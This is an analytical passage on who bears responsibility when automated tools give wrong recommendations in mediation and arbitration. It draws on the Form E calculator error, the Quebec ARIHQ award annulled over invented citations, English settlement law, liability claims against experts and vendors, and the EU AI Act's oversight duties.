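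Planting errors in live disputes risks sending one to the parties, so it is safer to plant them in closed cases mixed in with new ones. Reviewers may still resent being tested. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could use it to judge performance, and that reviewers may start adjusting their work to do well on whatever is measured. Tracking review times has the same problems, but it can help identify a reviewer who has probably stopped reading, such as one who approves longer and longer drafts in the same four minutes.

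### Reasons for agreeing

Asking for reasons only when an expert overrides the software, as many institutions would think to do, makes disagreeing take more effort and leaves no record of why anyone agreed. Lumbroso wants every consequential choice to come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that someone else can test.

For Ana's package, such a record might read, "Approved because Ana has read the pension statement and still gives it 20 points. I would have stopped if she had not read it." An expert who can't honestly write the first sentence has found a reason not to approve the package.

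Lumbroso gives the example of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges given identical risk scores used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The state did not require them to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed the cases together. His examples of recorded reasons working well come from his own software projects, and he presents them as illustrations rather than controlled evidence. Busy reviewers could also paste the same reason into every file. Mediators have a further difficulty, because a good reason may include something a party said in confidence. They could record such reasons separately from the file that both parties can see.

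### A second reviewer and the power to stop

Suppose a second reviewer with the same abilities checks the 875 recommendations that the first one approved. The second reviewer would catch 12 of the 20 remaining errors but would also reject about 86 sound recommendations. That is roughly seven mistaken rejections for each error caught, compared with three for the first reviewer. For small claims, it may make more sense to limit the second review to a random sample, or to the cases in which a mistake would harm a party most.

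Even 12 is optimistic, because it holds only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both read the same AI summary and it omits the email, both will probably miss the email. The second reviewer should start from the documents, without knowing what the first one decided.

These checks help only if the reviewer can act on what they reveal. Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, the human arbitrator can rewrite the entire draft, but only the association, or the parties by agreement, can remove a case that turns out not to suit the system. An arbitrator who realises that the tiler's claim depends on what someone said on the site, and that a witness is needed, must either persuade the association or the parties to remove the case or decide it on the documents.

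Arbitrators must also be able to afford to use this power. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's, and the rules do not specify how the association calculates the arbitrator's share. If it is a fixed sum, an arbitrator who spends two days rewriting a bad draft earns far less per hour than one who signs it after a brief review. Paying arbitrators by the hour would remove that difference but reduce the savings the association advertises.

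## Tracing a wrong recommendation to those responsible

Suppose the arbitrator signs the award without opening the tiler's email, and the tiler loses an $18,000 claim he should have won. The American Arbitration Association developed the system that misjudged the email and set the deadline for the review, and the builder may have known all along that the email was a proper notice. Someone has to establish what went wrong before anyone can divide responsibility among the three.

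### What makes a recommendation wrong

A bad result doesn't prove that the recommendation was wrong. If Ana keeps the house and house prices then fall by a fifth, she will regret the settlement, but nobody made a mistake if she understood that prices could fall. A package can also be wrong without anyone regretting it. Ben was happy with the first package, which gave him nearly nine extra points because Ana misunderstood the pension.

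A recommendation is wrong if there was a fault in what people entered, how the software produced its answer, or what someone told the parties about it. Six faults account for most cases.

| Fault | Who could have known | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact, such as an omitted savings account | The account's owner | The owner, or an expert who asked for bank statements | The entries beside the documents |
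| Weight that misstates a party's values, such as Ana's 20 points for the pension | An expert who asked Ana what the pension would pay | The expert | The question, her answer and each revision of her points |
| Missing issue, such as the date Ben moves out | Both parties | An expert who asked about the months after signing, or the form's designer | The blank form and the expert's notes |
| Computing fault, such as a total that ignores debts | Anyone who redid the sum | The developer, by testing | The program's version and a second run with the same inputs |
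| Invented source, such as a judgment that doesn't exist | Anyone who looked it up | The expert who relied on it, or the developer | The citation and a note of who opened the source |
| Sound output badly explained, such as equal scores described as equal money | The expert | The expert, or the developer if the words were on the screen | The screen and the explanation the party received |

The person who could have known about a fault may not have been able to prevent it. Ben knows he needs three months to find somewhere to live, but he may not realise that the form should have a place to say so. A developer can reduce the number of invented judgments but will never hear about most of those that remain. Several people can also each be fully responsible for the same fault. The developer is responsible for a bad formula, but so is a lawyer who saw an absurd total and said nothing.

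### The faulty Form E

Divorcing couples in England and Wales disclose their finances on Form E. The courts service, HMCTS, offered an online version that automatically calculated each person's net assets. In December 2015 the Ministry of Justice disclosed that the calculation was wrong. The courts minister told Parliament in a written statement, *Family Justice*, that the calculator failed to deduct certain liabilities (Vara, 2016). According to a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the fault was in table 2.20 of the form.

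Suppose a woman has a £200,000 share in a house, £50,000 in savings and £60,000 in debts. Her net assets are £190,000. If the calculator missed all her debts, the form would show £250,000. She might receive less or pay more as a result, and her husband would then gain without having done anything wrong.

In response to Pink Tape's *The Form E Fiasco* (2016), a post on a family barrister's blog, a reader named Nick Holmes offered a plausible explanation. According to Holmes, the form's instructions were to calculate the total by adding sections A to G and subtracting D, the liabilities. But A to G already included D, so subtracting it only cancelled it out. In the example, that gives 200 + 50 + 60 − 60 = 250. If Holmes is right, the programmer followed the instructions exactly, and the fault belongs to whoever wrote or approved them. The official statements do not confirm this, but his arithmetic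 fits their description.

The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch* reports that Nicola Matheson-Durrant of the Family Law Clinic in Ascot found the error when she noticed problems with a client's figures. The barrister calls her a McKenzie friend, the English term for someone who helps people in court when they have no lawyer. She was not acting as a solicitor.

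The Ministry learned of the fault on 10 December and put a corrected form online on 14 December. Vara says the wider implications "were not immediately recognised", and he ordered an investigation only when he heard of the problem on 16 December. The public notice, *Divorce form information* (2015), appeared the next day. For three days, new users had a working form while people who had already settled using the old one had no official warning.

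Early press reports suggested the error might affect 20,000 people. HMCTS staff then checked 36,527 cases and found that 3,638 of them, or 10 per cent, contained a wrong total from the faulty calculator. Of these, 2,235 had closed and 1,403 were still live, so staff could warn the courts about the live cases before the final orders.

Faulty versions were online twice, from April 2011 to January 2012 and from April 2014 to December 2015, and Vara does not explain why the faulty formula came back. Officials later found the same error in an old version of a related form, E1, where it affected three of the 459 cases they searched, according to a letter from the justice secretary (Gove, in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*).

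HMCTS wrote to everyone in the closed cases to apologise and explain that they could ask a court to change or cancel the order without paying a court fee. The application form, HMCTS's *Notice of application to vary or set aside a financial order* (2016), was only for people who claimed that the error had "materially or significantly" affected their order. Applicants had to work out for themselves, and explain, how and to what extent the Ministry's mistake had affected the order. According to the guidance, most applications would need a hearing.

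Nobody knows how many settlements the error changed, because the official figures count forms rather than settlements. The barrister expected very few, since solicitors mostly used their own software and judges worked through the figures themselves. Kim Beatson, a family lawyer quoted in New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015), also said that practitioners tended not to use the Ministry's version. Another reader of Pink Tape objected that if a judge had ever pointed out the error, the person using the form would have blamed it and the fault would have emerged much sooner. The barrister replied that people in a hearing correct a wrong sum and forget about it.

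If the barrister is right, the checks may have protected many couples while helping to hide the fault. Each lawyer or judge who corrected a total could have taken the error for one person's slip. The other 3,637 were found only when someone asked where the wrong number came from.

### The moral crumple zone

The Ministry accepted responsibility for Form E, but the lawyers who had relied on it were still worried. *Lawyers' Liability* (2015), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, warned that clients might bring claims against lawyers who had missed the error. The briefing called it a "moot point" whether lawyers had to check sums done by software designed for the task, unless the mistake was obvious.

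Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why blame can fall on the people nearest to a system. In her metaphor, a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

1. Many people control what an automated system does, including its designers, managers and regulators. The operator has only limited control.
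2. Formal rules can still place the responsibility on the operator. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even when the autopilot does most of the flying.
3. Regulators certify the technology separately from the people who use it. An autopilot counts as working if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned.
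4. After an accident, early news coverage tends to concentrate on what the operator did.

An operator may therefore take the blame for a failure that was largely outside their control. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

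Elish doesn't claim that this always happens, or that operators never make mistakes. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the technicians couldn't see the fault and partly because months of inquiries came before the publicity. Form E resembles the Therac-25 more than Three Mile Island. The software got a sum wrong, anyone could confirm it, and the form had the courts service's name on it.

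An error like Ana's would be easier to blame on the expert. The mathematical proof behind Adjusted Winner could serve the same purpose as the autopilot's certificate, because it covers only the calculation. A vendor could truthfully say that the program worked perfectly and that the expert was responsible for the points. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly objects that the phrase "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim the harm.

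Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines give mixed results, so they are a poor basis for predicting whom Ana would blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that people assigned more responsibility to the human than to the AI when the two shared a task. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites conflicting earlier work on cars. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when both it and the human driver erred, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more.

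### Why it helps to name someone

The obvious reply to Elish is that someone has to answer for the result. An expert who may have to explain the package to Ana in a year has good reason to read the pension statement now. The parties also need a person to question. If ten people contributed to a recommendation, each can blame the other nine, and the tiler cannot practically question a programmer he has never met. Elish partly agrees. She thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

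The reply works only if the named person can do something about the fault. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that responsible people need both discretion and a reason to fear punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have the fear without the discretion. An expert who can't inspect the program's weights or reject its package may respond to the threat of blame by writing longer disclaimers, which would not protect Ana.

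Separating the duty to explain a fault from the blame for it would resolve much of this disagreement. The expert can be the person Ana calls about any fault, including a bad formula, and can get the answer from the vendor. Whether the expert should also bear the consequences depends on what they could have known and done.

### When blaming the expert is fair

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer two conditions that help here, both of which they consider necessary for humans to be in control in a way that supports moral responsibility. They developed them for autonomous weapons, where a person may be present but do nothing except press a button when a light goes on.

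The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's relevant moral reasons. One way to test this is to change a fact or a reason and see whether the output changes as it should. In one example, a program seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Form E fails the same test, because the woman's total stays at £250,000 even if her debts rise from £60,000 to £160,000. Adjusted Winner does better, because the package changes when Ana's points for the pension change. But Ben has no way to make it account for his need for three more months in the house, because the points measure how much the couple want each item, not when they need it.

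The condition does not settle whose reasons should count. They could be the operator's, the designers' or the legislators'. In a negotiation they should mainly be the parties' own, within limits set by the law and the needs of any children, though people will disagree about where those limits are.

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one human who designed or operated the system. That person's responsibility may come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots should check before take-off that their systems will let them do what they may have to do. A pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a collision that nobody could have avoided once the plane was in the air. If the pilot did check, but an engineer's mistake made the check useless, the engineer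 is responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

On this account, it is fair to hold an expert responsible for a fault if a reasonable check, at the time or before the expert chose the program, would have revealed it and the expert could then have acted on it. The fault involving Ana's pension meets that standard, because the expert could have asked for the statement and rerun the program. It would not be fair to hold the family lawyer who reviews amica's suggestions responsible for missing a forgotten savings account, because the entries alone would not reveal it. Responsibility for that fault lies with the partner who forgot the account, and also with the commissions that run amica if they let couples believe the review would catch it.

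Responsibility is harder to assign for the default weights that a program fills in when a party skips a question. If the expert asked the vendor about them and got a false answer, the vendor is responsible. If the expert never asked, the expert shares the responsibility, like the pilot who skipped the check.

One trial run of Form E with invented figures would have exposed the fault. Anyone could have done it, but people have a good reason not to test an official form, and one test by the Ministry would have protected every user. The Ministry therefore bears most of the responsibility. A lawyer who had a client's £60,000 of debts and the £250,000 total on the same page has less excuse for missing the fault than one whose client owed £100.

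Tracing goes too far if it attributes every fault to the expert's choice to use the program. A pilot cannot inspect every part of the aircraft and has to rely on engineers and mechanics, just as a mediator has to rely on developers. What counts as a reasonable check is a matter of judgement and should depend on the stakes and on what the vendor lets the expert see.

Overseers may not hold a system's designers more responsible when the system limits their options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system limited participants to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants' judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options. If experts judge the same way, someone outside the case will have to ask how much choice the experts had.

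### What the parties' consent is worth

Ana and Ben both signed, and each could have refused. They also knew their own circumstances better than any expert. If Ben has since rented a flat relying on the agreement, it would be unfair to let Ana cancel it just because she has changed her mind. And a party who hid a savings account cannot blame the program for leaving it out.

These are good reasons to hold people to a settlement, but they apply only to risks the parties understood. Ana accepted that house prices might fall, but she did not knowingly accept a package that undervalued her pension. Nobody who signed an agreement based on Form E accepted that it might ignore their debts.

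Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt when they face a life-changing choice and take it up as their own, and drift when inertia or procedure carries them into it. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting, because people accept a path whose terms are too opaque to examine. Ana would be drifting if she signed because the screen showed 61.43 for both of them and the next button was labeled "accept".

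The argument is philosophical, and Ji gives no estimate of how often this happens. Taken too far, it would invalidate most consent, since few people could recalculate their own mortgage. But a borrower can reasonably rely on people who have checked the figures and will answer for them. When a party can't assess an output, their consent to it is roughly as sound as the checking behind it, provided that they knew how much checking there was. Ana is largely responsible for the gap if she declines a valuation after the expert has told her that nobody has valued the pension, explained why that matters and offered to arrange one, but not if the expert has said only that the program is reliable.

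The Form E scheme treated consent similarly. HMCTS's application form mentions consent orders, which courts make when a couple have already agreed, so couples who had agreed could still apply. But they had to show that the error mattered, and a couple who settled informally may have had no note of which figures persuaded them.

### The minimum record

Such a note would be part of the smallest record that makes tracing possible.

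| Part of the record | What it should contain | Ana and Ben's first package |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each figure, who entered it, any document behind it, and any default | Pension, 20 points, entered by Ana, who had seen only the balance |
| Versions | The program, its settings and the date | Adjusted Winner, set to equalise scores |
| Outputs shown | What each person saw, and when | 61.43 points each, seen only by the expert |
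| Changes | The old value, the new value and who changed it | Pension raised from 20 to 40 by Ana |
| Reasons | Why someone made a change or approved a package | Ana had read the pension statement |

Vendors will usually find it easiest to record the final decision, but that record is little help in establishing who was at fault. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with emergency response, recommends logging what operators could see when they approved something. Its example is an operator blamed for approving a triage category they could not check. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, want an auditable chain from the source data to the effects of a decision, with an entry whenever one AI agent hands over to another. In a negotiation, handovers between people matter just as much, especially when an expert turns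 a party's words into points.

The version matters because HMCTS could identify the faulty forms only by looking at the forms themselves. AOL's *Divorce couples urged to check information after online form blunder* (2015) reports that Matheson-Durrant likewise advised couples to check which version each of them had used. A spouse who had kept only the final total would have had nothing to check. With a language model, the record also has to include the text the model produced, because the same model may answer differently the next time.

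The record also has to be kept for years. The investigation that ended in January 2016 covered forms dating back to April 2011, and staff could not have found those cases if the courts had destroyed the files after a year. The vendor should not hold the only copy, since it may be one of those at fault. The parties cannot both receive the full record, because Ben would then see Ana's points and her private remarks to the expert. Each party could keep their own inputs and whatever both of them saw, and an independent reviewer could open the rest if there was a complaint.

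A missing issue is the hardest fault to trace, because it leaves no entry to inspect. The expert should therefore record the questions asked as well as the answers. If the record has no question about the first months after signing, a reviewer can see why the couple left out Ben's three months in the house.

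## What the law requires and what an injured party can claim

An injured party may not be able to reverse the result or recover the loss, even with a complete record of who made the mistake. That depends first on whether someone imposed the result or the parties agreed to it. In either case, bad terms are rarely enough. An award binds the tiler because he gave an arbitrator the power to decide, so he can challenge it by showing that the arbitrator did not use that power as agreed. Ana accepted her settlement, which is why it binds her, so she has to show that something was wrong with her acceptance.

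### An award built on five false authorities

The clearest example so far is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, which the Quebec Superior Court decided on 22 April 2026. The Centre de Santé Osman houses adults under contract with a public health authority in Montreal. It claimed C$1,225,000 for a period between 2019 and 2022 when, it said, it had places available but received no payment. The contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave what it called its final refusal on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, about 1,000 days later.

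The arbitrator heard the parties for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. He did not decide whether the authority owed the money. He cited five sources for his reasoning: an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the earlier award did not exist.

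Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. The first was that it violated public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code gives people three years to sue and forbids them to agree on a different limit. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, even a law this important, unless the result conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

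The second ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The authority replied that the law does not list the use of AI as a reason to annul an award. Sheehan agreed, but said this did not settle the matter. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten names, and they were entitled to a decision by the person they chose. He also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people often don't discover that their first impression was wrong until they try to justify it.

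The authority argued that proving the use of AI required an expert witness. Sheehan found the false references sufficient proof, because a fact in a civil case need only be more likely than not. The false references were the only legal sources the arbitrator had relied on for his own reasoning, so the judge concluded that he had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The ruling still allows arbitrators to use assistants, translators and AI, as long as the arbitrators remain responsible for the reasoning. Sheehan added that an award with a few false references, or one where AI played a minor part, might still be upheld. A court would have to weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award.

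The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, disputes the finding. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, he told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. A reader's comment in his name under Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) gives a similar account and explains that his duty of reserve prevented him from telling the court. If this is true, he decided the case himself but failed to check the authorities, and the court was wrong to find that he had delegated the decision. The court might have annulled the award anyway, because Sheehan also thought that a proper check could have changed the arbitrator's mind. That seems less likely if Jeanniot was only looking for citations to support a conclusion he had already reached.

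The court annulled the award, gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator and awarded costs. It did not award Osman any of the C$1,225,000. The new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again, this time citing the real decision about the 120-day notice. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) summarised the case in July and mentioned no appeal. Osman would struggle to get compensation from the arbitrator for its wasted time, since Quebec law protects arbitrators from lawsuits unless they acted in bad faith or committed an intentional or gross fault.

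### When the evidence is weaker

John LaPaglia made a similar accusation in the United States after losing an arbitration against Valve, the video game company. According to *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, published by the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award over the holidays, 15 days after the final submissions. LaPaglia said the award contained facts that nobody had put in evidence, including some about the gaming platform Roblox. He also said the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip.

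LaPaglia's evidence included a ChatGPT response that the award was likely AI-generated, which is one reason why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) doubted the claim. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether he was right. Bloomberg Government reports that the court lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than $75,000. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) adds that an earlier Supreme Court ruling, Badgerow, prevented the court from basing its jurisdiction on the original dispute. The dismissal therefore does not establish that American arbitrators may let AI decide cases.

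Other countries could follow Quebec. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Quebec rule closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in a United Nations model law that many countries have adopted. But most courts also require a substantial defect or an effect on the result. English law requires substantial injustice, and Mayer Brown notes that a challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the false citations. Osman's case might therefore have been harder in an English court, because a real decision supported a similar deadline.

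The tiler is in a weaker position than Osman because he agreed to let the AI Arbitrator draft his award. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* suggests that parties who make that choice will have very little room to seek annulment. He could still argue that the rules promised him a human review and that nobody carried it out. To prove this, he would need something like a log showing that the arbitrator never opened his email. According to Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*, the hardest cases are likely to be those with no invented sources to reveal the misuse. If the arbitrator did read the email and misunderstood it, the tiler has almost certainly lost his $18,000.

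### Why a bad settlement usually stands

A settlement is a contract, so parties who want to escape it have to rely on the rules for undoing contracts, which differ between countries. Under English law, the main grounds are mistake, misrepresentation and duress.

For a shared mistake to undo a contract, it normally has to be so basic that the parties could not perform anything resembling what they agreed. Courts apply this strictly to settlements because people settle to stop arguing about things they don't know. In Brennan v Bolt Burdon (2004), a woman agreed to drop an injury claim because, as the law then seemed to stand, she had served it too late. A later ruling in another case showed that she might have been in time, but the Court of Appeal still held her to the agreement.

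Ana's mistake about the pension helps her even less because Ben did not share it. A court may step in when one party knows that the other has misunderstood the terms, for example because of a misprinted price. Ana understood that the terms gave Ben the pension, but she misjudged what it was worth.

Misrepresentation requires a false statement that persuaded someone to agree. In Zurich Insurance v Hayward (2016), an insurer paid an injured worker almost £135,000 to settle a claim properly worth £14,720. It then learned from his neighbours that he had recovered long before the settlement. The Supreme Court allowed the insurer to undo the agreement, even though the insurer had suspected him of exaggerating when it paid.

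That rule applies to claims against the other party to the settlement. If the expert wrongly tells Ana that equal scores mean equal money, Ben has not misled her, so she generally cannot set the settlement aside unless the expert was acting for Ben or Ben knew about the false statement. The disabled claimant who bargained on the insurer's platform might have a better argument, because a court could treat a false figure there as the insurer's statement.

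Duress means illegitimate pressure that leaves a party no reasonable choice. If Ben threatened to hurt Ana unless she signed, she could undo the settlement. Her wish to be out of the house by summer is not duress, and neither is a screen that makes accepting easy. English law also recognises undue influence, which can apply when one person abuses another's trust. Undue influence might help a spouse whose partner has always handled the money and used that position to mislead or pressure her, but not one who merely knows less about pensions.

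Divorcing couples have some extra protection. Before an English court turns their agreement into an order, both must disclose their finances fully. In Livesey v Jenkins (1985), the House of Lords set aside such an order because the wife had not revealed that she was engaged to someone else. She had obtained the house partly because she was thought to need it. But a court will set an order aside only if the missing information would have led to a substantially different order. If Ben handed over the pension statement, he has disclosed it, even if Ana did not read it.

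The law therefore does not treat a bad recommendation as a special case. Ben can rely on the settlement, so Ana has to seek compensation from someone else.

### Claims against the expert

The expert is the obvious person for Ana to sue. She would have to show that the expert owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused her loss. Since Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), English law has allowed claims for purely financial losses when a professional takes responsibility for advice and the client reasonably relies on it.

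An expert's responsibility depends on the contract and on what the expert did. A mediator who only chairs the discussion may have promised no more than a fair process. One who also converts Ana's words into points, or tells her that a package is good for her, is easier to sue. Calling the work "facilitation" does not settle the question if the expert in practice gave advice.

Causation is difficult to prove because Ben would also have had to agree to a better settlement. Suppose an informed package would have been worth €40,000 more to Ana, and a court finds a 70 per cent chance that Ben would have accepted it. Her damages for the lost chance would be €28,000. The couple's earlier agreement to use equal scores would help her, since Ben would have had to abandon that agreement to refuse the package.

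Professional guidance can help a court decide what a careful expert would have done. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* compares guidelines from several arbitration bodies and finds that they agree most clearly that arbitrators must not delegate decisions to AI. They differ on how much help from AI is acceptable. The American Arbitration Association's guidance, which Gleiss Lutz quotes, lets arbitrators use AI for research and evidence if they still evaluate the case independently. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises arbitrators to avoid delegating even legal analysis to AI if it could influence the decision. Read strictly, that would rule out much of what the AI Arbitrator does, although the parties in those cases have agreed to it.

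Quebec's judges now have a stricter rule than the one Sheehan applied to arbitrators. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that the province's courts adopted after a newspaper reported fake case law in a judge's decision. Judges may use AI to correct or translate their own text and to find information in specified sources, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons.

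None of these guidelines is automatically the legal standard for a mediator. They would be most useful against an expert who relied on an invented source. Mayer Brown reports that English courts already treat checking AI output as a lawyer's personal duty, and that anyone can check a legal citation in minutes. The guidelines would help Ana less, because the expert's failure to ask about her pension had nothing to do with delegating a decision to AI. She would need evidence, perhaps from another mediator, of how careful mediators normally question a couple.

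### Immunity and missing proof

If a court appointed the expert, Ana may not be able to sue. In Wagshal v. Foster (1994), a court in Washington had sent Jerome Wagshal's property dispute to Mark Foster, a lawyer in its mediation programme. After Wagshal questioned his neutrality, Foster withdrew and wrote to the judge about the case. Wagshal later claimed that this had forced him to settle for less. The federal appeals court ruled that Foster, like a judge, had absolute immunity for acts within his official role.

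The argument for immunity is that few people would mediate for a court if every disappointed party could sue them. But immunity also protects careless mediators, and parties often have no say in whom the court appoints. The decision does not automatically cover a mediator a couple hires privately.

Confidentiality can defeat a claim even when the expert has no immunity. Michael Cassel accepted $1.25 million at the end of a fourteen-hour mediation in California. He then sued his lawyers, claiming that they had pressured him into taking less than he and they had agreed on beforehand. In Cassel v. Superior Court (2011), the California Supreme Court held that he could not use as evidence what he and his lawyers had said to each other in connection with the mediation, even in private. Since 2019, California lawyers have had to warn clients about this in writing before the clients agree to mediate,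 but the warning does not make the conversations admissible.

If Ana lived in California, the note showing that the expert never asked what the pension would pay might be useless in court. Other places make more exceptions to mediation confidentiality. In Farm Assist v DEFRA (2009), an English judge refused to excuse a mediator from giving evidence about whether a company had settled under economic duress. Ireland's Mediation Act 2017 allows evidence from a mediation in a negligence claim against the mediator. Experts who promise to keep a record should therefore tell the parties whether they could use it in court.

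### Claims against the vendor

When a fault in the program causes the loss, what the expert can recover from the vendor depends first on their contract. Experts usually buy software as businesses, and the contract may limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid. If the expert pays €60 a month and the limit is a year's fees, the vendor owes at most €720 towards Ana's €40,000. Courts in some countries can strike down unreasonable limits between businesses, but relying on this is risky for the expert. If the limit stands, the expert becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", bearing most of the loss for the program's fault.

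Ana has stronger rights if she bought the program herself in the EU. Unfair terms do not bind consumers, and EU rules on digital services require a program to do what the vendor promised in the contract. If it doesn't, she can ask the vendor to fix it, reduce the price or end the contract. She may also be able to claim the pension she lost, depending on national law. A notice that the program "does not give legal advice" may be fair warning to someone who expected a lawyer, but it should not excuse the vendor for a total that leaves out the debts.

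The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, looks more promising at first. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Contracts cannot exclude this liability. Member states must implement the directive by 9 December 2026, and their laws will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

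But the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain it, state that purely financial loss does not trigger liability. People can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data. The couple could have a claim if a program corrupted their only copies of their family photographs, but Ana could not claim under the directive for the loss of half a pension. If the settlement made her ill, she might recover the cost of treatment, but not the lost pension, because the illness did not cause that loss.

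The European Commission proposed another directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, including some claims for financial loss, but it announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Someone in Ana's position would therefore still rely mainly on national negligence and contract law.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm and places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers systems intended for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61 narrows this second group to systems for dispute resolution bodies whose proceedings produce legal effects for the parties.

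Whether a mediation tool falls under this depends on what it does and who uses it.

| Tool | Does it apply law to facts? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that drafts an arbitrator's award | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Court predictor that a mediation service uses to propose terms | Yes | Probably |
| Adjusted Winner | No, it divides items by points | Probably not, and it may not count as AI under the Act |
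| Language model that rewords the parties' messages | No | Probably not |

The second row is the most open to argument. A signed settlement seems to be an outcome with legal effects, and the recital refers to outcomes as well as decisions, though a vendor could argue that mediation has no legal effect until the parties choose to sign. The Act also exempts some systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A program that sorts documents by date would have a good case for this exemption, and a better one than a program that tells a couple what a court would probably award.

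A predictor sold directly to couples may escape this category because no dispute resolution body uses it. Couples without an expert could then have less protection than couples with one.

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider, usually the vendor, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, here perhaps a mediation service, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A service that gave its mediators ten minutes per package and no power to reject one would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

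Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the duty to enable awareness is enough. Automation bias also depends on the system's design and on working conditions, which the deployer often controls, yet the explicit duty falls on the provider. A regulator would also find it hard to prove that the bias caused a particular mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to draw on current research about how people work with AI. Their criticism fits the experiments in which experts sometimes followed wrong advice even after making their own estimates. An on-screen warning might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 without helping anyone notice Ana's 20 points.

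None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Once they apply, Ana could complain to a regulator, which could fine a company that broke the rules. The Act does not give her a claim for compensation, but she might cite a breach as evidence in a negligence case against the vendor or the mediation service.

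### Scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

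A company might try to avoid this rule by having its software produce only a score and letting someone else decide. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it had only produced her score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend to her. Otherwise, both could have avoided the rule, the agency because it had not refused the loan and the bank because it had not calculated the score.

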